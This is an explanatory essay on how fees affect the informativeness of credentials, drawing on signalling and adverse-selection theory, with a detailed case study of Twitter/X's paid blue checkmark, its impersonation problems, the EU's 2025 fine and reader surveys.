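# Selling verification: whether paid credentials weaken trust in AI developers, auditors and agents

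## What a credential tells a stranger, and what a price does to it

A credential is a mark, certificate or signed record by which one party tells strangers something about another. Examples include a university degree, a hygiene grade in a restaurant window and a badge beside a name online. An issuer grants the credential, a holder displays it, and a reader, who may be a person or a computer program, relies on it. Readers need credentials because they usually cannot check who a stranger is or how they behave. An artificial intelligence company's customers cannot watch it train and guard its models. When an AI agent, a program that acts on somebody's behalf, visits a website, the site's operator cannot see whom the agent represents. Companies now sell certificates, audit reports and identity records to supply this missing information.

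Nearly every issuer charges somebody, so a price doesn't by itself ruin a credential, but some prices do. In November 2022 Twitter began selling the checkmark that had shown an account was who it claimed to be. The mark looked the same, but its meaning changed. When does a price make a credential uninformative, and could that happen to the credentials of AI developers, their auditors and AI agents? Much of the relevant theory is about fifty years old.

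### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows what happens to a market when buyers cannot see quality and have no mark to help them judge it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize for Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information.

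Akerlof's example is the used car. An owner learns over time whether her car is a good one or a lemon, American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, so she keeps it. The cars left on sale are then worse than average, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

In his numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values her car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides if buyers knew its quality. If they don't, then at a price of 1 only the owners of cars with quality between 0 and 1 will sell. The average car on offer has quality 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then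 withdraw them and the average car on offer is again worth three quarters of the price to a buyer. As a result, no car sells at any price.

Adverse selection occurs when those keenest to take part are worse than average. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had trouble buying medical insurance. Each rise in premiums drove away healthier applicants and left insurers with sicker ones, so charging more did not make the group worth insuring. A credential suffers adverse selection when those who most want it are worse than the average of everyone who could hold it.

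Akerlof argued that dishonesty in such a market does harm beyond the money buyers lose to cheats, because fear of being cheated also prevents honest trade. He listed institutions that reduce the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name gives a disappointed customer a way to retaliate. Licences and diplomas certify that a doctor or a barber has reached some level of skill. But he noted that the certifier "must be credible". In his example, when employers distrust a school, even its able pupils lose the benefit of their diplomas. Buyers cannot see the quality of a credential either, so it can also turn out to be a lemon.

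### When a signal separates good from bad

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how a mark that people can choose to acquire can carry information. Employers cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can observe things such as schooling. If schooling brings higher pay, everyone has a reason to acquire it, and if everyone did, it would not distinguish one applicant from another.

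Spence's answer rests on what he called "a critical assumption", that a credential costs less productive people more to acquire. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and it adds nothing to anyone's output. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and pays them those amounts. A less productive worker earns 1 without studying and nets 2 − y* by studying, so he doesn't study if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2 by studying, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study. The employer then finds that the workers he hires are as productive as he expected, so he keeps his belief.

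That outcome is called separating, because the types act differently and an observer can tell them apart. Spence showed that the same market can also settle into pooling, where the types act alike and can't be distinguished. If the two groups are equally numerous, an average worker is worth 1.5. If employers also assume that anyone with less education than y* is unproductive and anyone else is average, then everyone gains by studying up to y*, as long as y* is below 0.5. Employers then learn nothing from a worker's education, yet any worker who skips it is treated as unproductive. Spence concluded that a market can sustain "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". This can happen even when education costs both groups the same. An industry's universal demand for a certificate is therefore poor evidence that the certificate separates better candidates from worse ones.

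In Spence's model, workers with the same schooling receive the same wage, so only differences in what schooling costs them can separate them. The gain from a credential can also differ, and it may be far larger for a cheat than for an honest holder. To separate good types from bad, a credential must therefore be worth more than it costs to good types and less than it costs to bad types. Either a higher cost or a smaller gain for bad types will keep them away. A flat price provides neither, because everyone pays the same and the buyers are those who gain most.

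A hurdle can deter abler applicants more than others. *The Selection of Talent*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, reports a field experiment in Ethiopia in which an employer attracted more talented applicants by offering jobseekers a small payment for applying. The researchers estimated that applying was expensive and that it cost abler people more, the reverse of Spence's assumption. An application fee in that labour market would therefore have screened out talent.

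### The reader's arithmetic

A signal, to a reader, is an act or mark that good and bad types show at different rates, so that seeing it changes the reader's estimate. By how much follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let q be the share of good types in the whole population, g the fraction of good types who hold the credential, and b the fraction of bad types who hold it. On seeing the credential, a reader should believe the holder to be good with probability

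qg / (qg + (1 − q)b).

Multiplying the odds that a stranger is good by the likelihood ratio, g/b, gives the odds that a holder is good. At a ratio of 1, holding the credential doesn't change the odds. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), a study of the seals that websites display to reassure visitors, Benjamin Edelman showed that a seal should raise a rational reader's trust only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do, which corresponds to a ratio above 1. He also proved that this is equivalent to a condition that is easier to check against data: sites with the seal must be trustworthy more often than sites without it.

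Suppose, as an invented example, that 9,000 of 10,000 accounts are good and 1,000 are bad, so the share of good accounts, q, is 0.9. An issuer that examines applicants strictly gives its mark to 5% of the good accounts and 0.1% of the bad ones, which is 450 good accounts and 1 bad one. A reader who sees the mark can be about 99.8% sure that the account is good.

Now suppose the issuer drops the examination and sells the mark to anyone, and 2% of the 9,000 good accounts and 20% of the 1,000 bad ones buy it. The mark then has 180 good holders and 200 bad ones, so a reader should be about 47% confident that a marked account is good. Before any marks were issued, a reader could have been 90% confident in an account with no history. Accounts without the mark are now good about 92% of the time, so a careful reader should treat the mark as a warning.

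If the issuer lets its 451 old holders keep the mark and sells an identical one to the 380 new buyers, 630 of the 831 holders, or 76%, are good. That is still worse than no mark. The old holders have lost most of what set them apart, even though they have done nothing different.

The fee and the issuer's good intentions affect the formula's result only through g and b, so an expensive credential can be informative and a free one can be useless.

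### Identity and quality

The arithmetic depends on what counts as a "good" holder, which differs between credentials. An identity credential, such as a passport, establishes who the holder is, but not how well the holder behaves. Its issuer therefore counts a swindler who trades under his own name as a good type and an impostor as a bad one. A quality credential, such as a hygiene grade, establishes that the holder meets some standard of conduct, security or safety.

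Suppose the 1,000 bad accounts in the invented example are 100 impostors and 900 swindlers using their real names. An identity check admits 5% of applicants who use their real names and 0.1% of impostors. The credential then goes to 450 honest accounts, 45 swindlers and, on average, 0.1 impostors. The chance that an account belongs to the name on it is 99% without the credential and 99.98% with it, but the chance that the account is honest rises only from 90% to 91%. A reader who takes the credential as a sign of honesty is making a large mistake, even though the issuer has made none.

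Identity still helps with quality indirectly. Akerlof's disappointed customer can stop buying from a brand only if they can recognise the seller next time. Readers can look up a named holder's record, complain about the holder or sue. This protects them only if the holder has a record and something to lose, and an identity credential provides neither.

### Who applies

The holding rates g and b come out of decisions, and the decisions follow a simple rule. Someone applies for a credential if

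(chance of passing × value of the credential) − cost of complying > fee.

The cost of complying covers paperwork and any change in conduct that the standard requires. The rule assumes that the applicant pays the fee whether or not the application succeeds.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine firms in ten are honest and a credential costs $100. The credential would be worth $400 to the 2% of honest firms that are new or obscure, but only $50 to the other 98%, whose customers already know them. One in five fraudulent firms has a scheme that the credential would make $1,500 more profitable, and the rest have no use for it.

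The first example is a strict check that passes 95% of honest applicants and 5% of fraudulent ones, with $20 of paperwork and a $100 fee per attempt. Before the fee, an obscure honest firm expects to gain 0.95 × $400 − $20 = $360, so it applies. A fraudulent firm expects 0.05 × $1,500 − $20 = $55, which is less than the fee, so it stays away. Without the fee, it would apply, and would keep applying if the issuer allowed repeated attempts, because it would spend an average of $400 on twenty attempts to win a credential worth $1,500. With the fee, those twenty attempts cost $2,400. The honest firm pays about $126 on average, including the cost of reapplying after a wrongful rejection. The credential therefore costs the fraudulent firm about nineteen times as much, which satisfies Spence's condition.

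The fee has a drawback even in this case. The ninety-eight well-known honest firms expect to gain only $27.50 from applying, which is less than the fee, so they don't apply, though they would if the check were free. As a result, readers will seldom see the mark, although they can trust it when they do.

If the seller drops the check but keeps the $100 fee, anyone who pays passes, with no paperwork. The obscure honest firms buy because the mark is worth $400 to them, and so do the fraudulent firms with a scheme. The well-known honest firms still decline. As in the open sale above, 2% of honest firms and 20% of fraudulent firms hold the mark, so a reader can be only 47% confident that a holder is honest. The same fee kept out every fraudulent firm when it was combined with the check. Raising it makes matters worse, because only fraudulent firms buy between $400 and $1,500, and nobody buys above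 that.

The credential's value also depends on its reputation, so it falls for every holder as readers learn which firms have it. If the value drops to a fifth, the obscure honest firm gains only $80 and stops paying, while the fraudulent firm still gains $300 and keeps paying. In Akerlof's used-car market, the good cars likewise leave first. The number of holders may matter too. *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, by Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, summarises a 2015 study of eBay by Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, which found that a seller's badge was worth more when few sellers held one.

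A fee with no check stops one kind of abuse. A spammer who earns fifty cents from each of thousands of accounts will not pay $5 apiece for credentials. But the fee will not stop a fraudster who needs only one convincing credential and makes a lot of money from it. Whether an unchecked fee helps or harms therefore depends on how much abusers earn per credential.

### Three ways to pay an issuer

Credential fees come in three kinds, which have different effects. An applicant owes an examination fee whether it passes or fails, but owes a success fee only if it passes. A badge subscription buys the credential without any substantive check.

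The firms of the last example respond to the same $100 as follows. The table gives what each expects to gain from one application.

| Arrangement | Obscure honest firm | Fraudulent firm with a scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Examination fee, strict check | $260: applies | −$45: stays away |
| Success fee, strict check | $265: applies | $50: applies |
| Badge subscription, no check | $300: buys | $1,400: buys |

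The arrangements are nearly interchangeable for an honest firm, which may be why people confuse them. For a fraudulent firm, a success fee is very different from an examination fee, even when the check is equally strict, because failing costs almost nothing. If the issuer allows unlimited attempts, the fraudulent firm spends about $400 on paperwork and $100 on the eventual pass, and comes out $1,000 ahead. Every fraudulent firm with a scheme ends up holding the credential, so the holding rates are again 2% and 20%, the same as with no check. An issuer that charges a success fee therefore has to limit attempts to keep its strict check useful.

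It also has a reason to relax the check, since each rejection costs it $100. An examiner can have the same incentive without a success fee in its contract. Under an issuer-pays or client-pays arrangement, the party being examined chooses and pays its examiner. Even if the examiner charges a flat fee, it loses future income if clients who fail go elsewhere the next year.

*How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) models another variant, in which an intermediary charges one fee to test an asset and another to disclose the score. Buyers cannot see whether an asset was tested, so they assume that an owner who discloses no score is hiding a low one. This pushes owners of tested assets to pay for disclosure. The disclosure fee resembles a success fee because owners pay it when they have a score worth showing. In the model, the intermediary can secure a profit whether or not it makes buyers and sellers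 better off. The paper concludes that a large and profitable certification industry is not in itself evidence that certification helps the market.

### When spending money is itself a signal

Bill Gross, founder of the search-advertising company Overture, reportedly proposed using "money as a filter" to clean up search results. He thought only good sites could afford to advertise, so payment would screen out the bad ones. Edelman cites the remark as a rival to his own view. Economists have a serious version of Gross's argument.

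The idea that buyers can learn something from the fact that a brand advertises goes back to Phillip Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974). Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which show only in use. The cut of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of tinned tuna is an experience quality. Buyers cannot learn how tuna tastes from an advertisement that praises it, because makers of bad tuna would make the same claim. Nelson argued that buyers learn only that the brand advertises, which is useful if better brands have more to gain from being tried. He gave several reasons why they do, including that buyers come back to a good product and that advertising helps them remember its name.

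Some invented figures illustrate the mechanism. A good seller earns $10 on each sale, and a customer who tries the product buys it five times. A bad seller also earns $10, but only once. If winning a new customer takes $30 of conspicuous spending, the good seller gains $20 and the bad seller loses $20. A buyer who sees the spending can therefore infer quality from it, even though the money bought only attention. Economists call this money-burning. The formal models they built on Nelson's idea in the 1980s show that the good seller's advantage depends heavily on repeat custom, and that lower production costs for bad products can outweigh it. If bad products are much cheaper to make, the bad seller earns more on its single sale, and the advantage shrinks or reverses. Studies of whether advertised products are in fact better have found weak and mixed results.

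Repeat custom can make an outlay a credible signal, as unequal schooling costs do in Spence's model, because it makes the outlay worth more to a good seller than to a bad one. That advantage can disappear if a fraud takes $200 from its one victim, since any outlay a good seller could afford would still be worthwhile for the fraud. It can also disappear if a cheat can return under a new name and so doesn't need repeat customers, or if buyers never learn that they were cheated. Economists use the term credence goods for products whose quality remains unclear even after use, such as a repair that may have been unnecessary. Much of what a safety or security certificate covers is a credence good, since customers whose data have not leaked so far cannot tell whether they were well protected or lucky.

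Edelman's evidence on search advertising fits those limits. He cites Animesh and colleagues, who found that higher-quality sellers bid more for advertising when buyers could inspect the goods, while lower-quality sellers bid more for experience and credence goods. Edelman's own measurements went against Gross. Advertisements at the leading search engines were more than twice as likely as unpaid results for the same search to lead to an untrustworthy site. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of the company whose site ratings he used.

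A badge subscription is a weak form of money-burning because it costs only a few dollars a month, which a fraudster recovers from the first victim. The brands Nelson describes spend sums that they can recover only through years of business.

### How long a worthless mark can last

Edelman raised the objection that worthless marks should be rare. If a mark carries no information, readers should learn to ignore it, holders should stop paying for it, and the issuer should go out of business. He offered two reasons why such marks may persist.

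One is a steady supply of newcomers. In Edelman's model, some of a site's visitors trust any seal, while experienced visitors ignore it. The site buys the seal if the extra profit from naive visitors exceeds the price. Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors a year, one in ten is naive, and the seal makes a naive visitor one percentage point more likely to buy. The site gains 100 sales a year. The seal is then worth $500 a year to an honest site that makes $5 a sale, and $5,000 to a fraudulent site that makes $50. Famous sites gain almost nothing because their visitors already trust them, so some of the best candidates never apply. Edelman acknowledged that the model is static and that its visitors never revise their beliefs. He thought it suited a market where new users were still arriving in large numbers.

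The other reason is slow learning, which affects experienced readers too. In a second model, each reader's belief about the lowest quality an issuer will certify is a weighted average of the old belief and the true current minimum. If the old belief has a weight of 0.8 and the true minimum drops from 0.9 to 0.3, readers' estimates over the next four periods are 0.78, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.55. Readers who require at least 0.6 keep trusting the mark for three periods after it stops deserving trust, and the delay would be longer if the mark's past had been better.

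Nelson had noticed something similar in the law on clothing labels. Without a law against false labels, nobody believes labels, so few people are deceived. When the state enforces such a law moderately well, buyers come to believe that labels are usually right, and false labels become profitable. By that reasoning, someone with bad intentions gains most from buying a credential that its issuer used to guard strictly and has only just begun to sell.

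## How Twitter's blue checkmark went on sale, and who bought it

Twitter's checkmark had thirteen years of vetting behind it when the company began to sell it in November 2022.

### What the badge certified before the sale

Twitter introduced the badge, which was free, in June 2009 because people were impersonating celebrities on the service and it had decided that removing fake accounts after they appeared wasn't enough. Applicants originally had to confirm who they were, that the account was theirs and that they were notable, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which penalised the company over the badge. A photograph of a driving licence could serve as proof of identity, according to *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

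Twitter required verified accounts to be "active," "notable," and "authentic." The authenticity requirement made the badge an identity credential. The notability requirement restricted who could have one, and in many categories an account had to be in the top 0.05% in its region by followers or mentions. Other platforms, including Facebook in 2013 and Instagram in 2014, followed Twitter's model and also required accounts to be authentic.

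Because only prominent people could get the badge, it also came to suggest that the holder was important. Twitter paused verification in November 2017 because it was causing confusion. In May 2021 the company tried to open it to ordinary users, but stopped after demand was too high and some fake accounts were verified.

### Two days in November

Elon Musk took over Twitter on 28 October 2022. Four days later he condemned its "lords & peasants system" for checkmarks and promised "Blue for $8/month". On 9 November the company began giving checkmarks to anyone who subscribed to Twitter Blue for $7.99 a month, without requiring proof of identity.

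A former Twitter employee told the Commission that several teams, including the legal team, had shared a document with the decision-makers before the launch. In it, they warned of impersonation, especially around elections, and of confusion between the old badge and the new one.

Impersonators immediately bought badges and posed as Donald Trump, Rudy Giuliani, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve. The best-known case involved Eli Lilly, an American drug company that makes insulin. Somebody bought a badge for the account @EliLillyandCo and announced that insulin was now free. The post spread quickly, and patients and healthcare workers reacted with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account.

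By then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars on unusually heavy trading. Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to establish whether the tweet caused the fall. They also note that the tweet was partly a satire on the price of insulin. Its author may not have wanted money, in which case comparing the fee with the profit from a fraud would not explain the purchase. Someone with a joke or a grievance only has to think that impersonating Eli Lilly for eight hours is worth $8.

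Twitter stopped selling the badge on 11 November, two days after it had started.

### The relaunch and the end of the old badges

On 25 November Musk announced that the blue badge would return, alongside a gold one for companies and a grey one for governments. He promised that staff would manually authenticate every account before its badge appeared. Sales resumed on 12 December with new conditions. An account needed a confirmed phone number and no recent profile changes, and it had to be at least 90 days old, a minimum Twitter later cut to 30.

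Twitter now required accounts to be "complete", "active", "secure" and "non-deceptive". It no longer required them to be "authentic", and "non-deceptive" is a much weaker requirement. The European Commission gives the example of an account named Anonymous Joe, which can easily be non-deceptive but could not be authentic, because nobody can confirm that it belongs to the person it names.

The phone number requirement was easy to meet. In January 2023 a *Washington Post* journalist got a badge for an account impersonating Senator Ed Markey by renaming an existing account and buying a temporary number. Xiao and colleagues considered the new safeguards more a defence against bots than a check on identity.

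The company did carry out some review. It told the Commission that software compared each applicant's name and picture with those of accounts that already had the badge, and that staff looked for signs of impersonation. The Commission estimated from the number of reviewers and applications that reviewers spent an average of no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The automatic comparison also seems to miss impostors who copy a celebrity who doesn't subscribe, because that celebrity has no badge to match against. The company relies on users to report the fakes that get through, which is close to the method that Twitter had found inadequate in 2009.

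For several months the old holders and the new subscribers displayed the same badge. At first readers could tell them apart by clicking on the badge in a profile, but Twitter later removed that distinction. On 24 March 2023 it announced the end of the old programme, and from 1 April it began removing badges from holders who did not subscribe. This stopped the mixing of vetted and unvetted holders, but it meant that a real public figure might have no badge while an impostor had one.

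Musk renamed Twitter to X in July 2023, and Twitter Blue became X Premium. That September, reports confirmed that X had hired a contractor, Au10tix, to check government identity documents. Subscribers can take this check, but they don't need it for the badge. Those who pass get an extra line, "This account has been ID verified", in the window that opens when a reader clicks on their badge. The badge looks the same either way, so most readers will never see the result of the check.

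### The case for charging

Musk argued that charging for the badge would deter bots and fake accounts, and that selling it to everyone would open up a closed status system.

The complaint about status was fair, because under the old rules an ordinary person who was being impersonated could not get a badge, even with good proof of identity. But Twitter could have dropped the notability condition and kept the identity check. The attempt in 2021 had shown that checking everyone was difficult, and an examination fee could have helped pay for the work. Instead, Twitter introduced what was largely a badge subscription. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, later began selling a badge that does require government photo identification.

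Xiao and colleagues advise against demanding identity documents from everyone because activists, journalists and sex workers may need anonymity to avoid retaliation, and some people have no documents. This is a good reason to let such people have accounts and buy extra features, but it does not justify labelling their accounts "verified".

The argument about bots has some force, because the fee is an expense for a spammer with thousands of accounts. The former Twitter employee whom the European Commission interviewed agreed that raising the cost of an account could work against "a certain type of spam", but said Twitter also attracted "cost-insensitive actors", such as governments running manipulation campaigns around elections, for whom $8 is trivial.

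The fee didn't stop ordinary fraudsters either. The Commission quotes a warning from the security company Kaspersky that fraudsters were buying badges to pose as well-known brands. One customer of a travel-booking service complained on X about a missing refund, addressing a badged account that impersonated the company and tried to defraud its victims. Between May 2023 and May 2024, an independent researcher published six analyses of fraud involving the badge, including one of accounts that posted cryptocurrency spam disguised as advertisements.

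These cases show that the price failed to deter some abusers, but not how many it did deter. Finding out would require comparing the share of fake accounts among subscribers with the share among everyone else. The Commission thought the answer legally irrelevant. It accepted that a system which made fakes less common among badge holders might be "reasonable and even desirable", but said that X was telling users that each of these accounts was verified. A reader deciding how far to trust a badge, however, needs to know how common fakes are among accounts with and without one.

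When sales resumed in December 2022, Twitter also gave subscribers priority in search results, mentions and replies, and said this would make scams, spam and bots less visible. That would work only if subscribers were more honest than other users. If they were less honest, the policy would make scams more visible. Higher visibility is worth most to people who profit from reaching strangers, including both fraudsters and honest self-promoters.

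X Premium's other benefits work in the opposite direction. They include fewer advertisements, longer posts and the ability to edit posts, so some people subscribe for reasons unrelated to how trustworthy they look. These subscribers may make badge holders more trustworthy on average than they would be if X sold the badge alone. Theory doesn't predict which effect is larger.

### Which accounts gained badges

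Xiao and colleagues at Princeton University could measure who bought the badge because they started collecting data the day before the first sale. On 8 November 2022, they gathered a random sample of more than 15 million English-language tweets from October and recorded whether the accounts that posted them had badges. They checked the same accounts again on 10 January 2023, about a month after the relaunch. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the second date as January 2022.) After removing deleted accounts, they had 2.85 million accounts left.

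About 22,500 of these had a badge under the old rules. Another 23,300 had none in November but had bought one by January. These buyers were only about 0.8% of the accounts that could have bought a badge, but they now held more than half of the blue badges in the sample, excluding accounts that had moved to gold or grey marks. Twitter was then selling subscriptions in only five countries.

Only 438 of the old badge holders, about 2%, had also subscribed. The old holders still had their badges for free, so this is weak evidence of how many would pay to keep them.

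To learn what kinds of accounts these were, the researchers drew 200 at random from each of three groups: new subscribers, old holders who had not subscribed, and all accounts regardless of badge. They discarded accounts that were no longer accessible or didn't post mainly in English, which left 157 subscribers, 173 old holders and 149 accounts from the third group. Two researchers then read the tweets and classified the accounts by hand.

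| Type of account | New subscribers | Old holders | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 58.0% | 0.6% | 77.9% |
| Influencer or celebrity | 19.1% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Business | 17.2% | 19.1% | 4.7% |
| Fan account | 3.8% | 0% | 10.1% |
| Non-profit or other organisation | 1.3% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Journalist or news outlet | 0.6% | 36.4% | 0% |
| Government | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Politician | 0% | 2.9% | 0% |

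The paper lists the share of personal accounts among old holders as 0.58, or 58%, but the column adds up to 100% only if the share is 0.0058, or one account out of 173.

Almost no subscribers were journalists, partly because many journalists already had badges and the researchers excluded earlier badge holders from the subscriber group. Influencers and businesses made up 36% of subscribers but 11% of all accounts. An "influencer" here is anyone who mainly promotes their own work, however small their following. The badge was therefore especially popular with people who had something to sell or promote, as one would expect of a subscription that includes extra reach.

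Subscribers were also more likely than accounts in the comparison group to promote a particular cryptocurrency or NFT, a type of digital collectible. More of them supported Republican politicians or opposed Democratic ones, and they spoke more favourably of Musk. All of these differences were statistically significant. The paper shows their sizes only in charts, but a slight difference would be unlikely to reach significance in groups this small. The old checkmark holders' party leanings did not differ significantly from those of accounts in general, so the political skew began with the paid subscription.

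Xiao and colleagues interpret the cryptocurrency result as a sign that promoters were buying the badge to make their projects look legitimate. That is plausible, and would be adverse selection. But promoting a cryptocurrency isn't necessarily fraudulent, and the researchers did not count frauds or impostors, so the study doesn't show how likely a badge holder is to be genuine. The political result suggests that buying the badge had become partly a way to show support for Musk, which has nothing to do with honesty. This may have put off honest people who disliked him.

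The measurements also come from an unusual period, four weeks after the relaunch, when the new badges still benefited from the reputation of the old ones. The sample over-represents accounts that tweet often, because the researchers found accounts through their tweets.

### The European Commission's decision

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* attributes €45 million of it to the checkmark and the rest to X's handling of advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission did not publish its reasoning, but the judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released the text of the decision in late January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

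Article 25(1) of the Act forbids platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission argued that users had learned over thirteen years to read the badge as proof that Twitter had checked an account's identity, and that X had then dropped the check but kept the badge's design and wording. Anyone who clicked on a subscriber's badge would read "This account is verified", although X had not checked the account's identity.

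X published an explanation of the new rules, but readers had to click three times from a post to reach it. The Commission also found that X knew of the problem. X had written in its own risk assessment that some users might mistakenly think it had verified subscribers' identities. Yet it told the Commission it had done no research into how users understood the badge. The Commission added that X profited from the confusion, because the badge's old meaning helped sell subscriptions.

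X replied that its users knew about the change because the press had covered it widely. The Commission answered that the coverage was mostly in English and had faded by early 2024, while X had around 100 million users in the EU, which has 24 official languages. New users might never have seen it. Germany's regulator, in an early and cursory assessment, had called X's explanation transparent and thought the publicity should have created some awareness. But the Commission judged that a help page could not make up for a misleading interface.

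X also complained that the Commission had not tested whether the average European user was deceived. The Commission had relied partly on an American survey by Xiao and colleagues, which X criticised as small and written by students. The Commission thought it did not need its own test, because calling an account verified when nobody has verified it is obviously deceptive. That may be enough in law, but it does not show how many Europeans were misled.

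X's broadest objection was that the Act does not require platforms to verify anyone. The Commission agreed. X may sell a badge without checking identities, as long as it does not present the badge as the result of a check. The objection does not address the finding, which concerned what X claimed about its subscribers.

### The appeal

X appealed to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on 16 February 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the eight arguments of X.AI Holdings, a parent company of X that is also liable for the fine. Only one concerns the badge. The company argues that the Commission interpreted the phrase "free and informed decisions" too broadly by applying it to users' general impressions of a service. It also says the Commission ignored the Act's aim of promoting free speech and infringed its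 freedom to do business. The other arguments cover matters such as who counts as the provider of X and whether the company had proper access to the evidence.

On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to the court to support X. A senior department official accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). This accusation challenges the Commission's power over X but doesn't address whether the badge misleads people. A Commission spokesman responded the next day that it had "a very solid case", according to *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The case was still pending at that point.

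### From "verified" to "Premium"

The Commission asked X to stop describing accounts as verified when no reliable verification has taken place, and to explain the badge more clearly and prominently. It also asked X to end the misleading boost for badge holders and publicise all these changes, but it did not ask for a new badge.

X had already tried explaining the badge in a banner, which it showed to users in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries) between May and September 2025. By X's count, the banner reached more than 90 million users or devices. The Commission was unimpressed because each user saw the notice once and then went back to the same interface.

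After the decision, X began calling badge holders in the European Economic Area "Premium" users instead of "verified" ones. Its help page says the badge "does not mean that the account has been ID verified". The same page tells prospective subscribers that "It's business as usual" and still lists higher placement for replies among the benefits of Premium.

Unlike the old label, the new one is accurate, and it directly addresses the first of the Commission's demands. But people scrolling through posts see a blue tick beside a name, and must click on it or visit a help page to learn what it means. Samyn and Rossetti (2026) make this objection in *Renting credibility*, on behalf of BEUC, the European consumers' organisation. They write that X changed what the badge meant but "did not change its appearance", and that people still read it as a mark of trust. Their evidence is that users regularly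 call the holders "verified users", which suggests that some users are confused but doesn't show how many.

BEUC also says that scammers can buy this credibility from $3 a month. That seems slightly wrong, because X's cheapest tier boosts replies but doesn't include the checkmark. Scammers who want it must pay for the next tier up, though the extra cost hardly matters if their fraud is profitable.

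It is unclear whether the European Commission accepts X's new "Premium" label as a remedy for the deceptive checkmark. In July 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced the approval of X's plans for advertising records and researchers' access to data. It does not mention how X should fix the checkmark, because that was subject to a separate deadline. According to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026), X had 60 working days to say how it would end the deceptive use of the badge and 90 to submit a plan on advertising and data.

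Xiao and colleagues had recommended a more thorough solution in 2023: giving subscribers a badge that looks different from a verification mark. The messaging service Signal, for example, gives its donors a badge without a tick. Such a change would cost X a lot of money, because a new symbol would have no established reputation and subscribers would be paying only for reach and features. Xiao and colleagues also mention a "cynical perspective", that Twitter deliberately used one badge for both subscription and verification to make more money.

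## What readers thought the checkmark meant

In Spence's model, employers learn what schooling implies by seeing how their hires perform. People who see a badge get much less feedback, since someone who trusts an impostor may never find out. Surveys and experiments from before and after Twitter's sale give some idea of how far readers' beliefs lagged behind the badge's new meaning.

### Before the sale

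*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 748 Americans in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. In the larger one, each participant saw an invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about bacteria in soda fountains. The tweet carried the checkmark, the words "Verified account" or neither. Before mentioning badges, the researchers asked whether the participant was likely to act on the tweet, for example by avoiding the restaurant.

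Of those who saw the checkmark, 53.1% were inclined to act, compared with 51.2% of those who saw no mark. The odds ratio was 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31), where 1 means no effect. George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019) describes a separate study, which found that the checkmark had no effect on the credibility of news posts or the organisations sharing them.

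Most participants understood the badge: 74.3% explained in their own words that Twitter had confirmed whose account it was, and only 5.9% thought that verified accounts were more trustworthy sources. Vaidya and colleagues suggest that people may be better than expected at telling authenticity from truth. But the participants had never heard of the accounts in the experiment, so it did not test the badge's main purpose, which was to distinguish a known person from an impostor. A sensible reader would have ignored the badge, because proof that a tweet really came from "The Food Critic" is not evidence that he has good taste in restaurants.

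Many participants also gave the badge little attention. Only 57% later recalled correctly, with at least some confidence, whether their tweet had one.

### Knowing about the fee but not the missing check

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023, soon after Twitter resumed selling checkmarks. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the US population by gender, age and race. When asked what a "verified" badge meant in general, 61% wrote that the holder was who they claimed to be. Only 9% mentioned payment, and 7% mentioned credibility.

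The researchers then listed nine possible requirements and asked which ones applied to verification in general and on three platforms. The table shows the answers for two of them.

| Verification | Platform confirms identity | Holder pays |
|---|---|---|
| In general | 87% | 8% |
| On Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| On TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| On Twitter | 52% | 57% |

Most people knew that Twitter charged for the badge, but about half wrongly thought that it still checked identity. The percentages for these two answers add up to more than 100%, so between 25 and 154 people gave both. They thought holders paid and also passed an identity check, when Twitter was selling the badge by subscription. Knowing that a credential costs $8 a month doesn't tell readers whether the issuer also checks identity.

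Their belief was wrong about the rules but less wrong about the badges on display, because nearly half of the blue badges in the researchers' sample of accounts still belonged to people Twitter had vetted.

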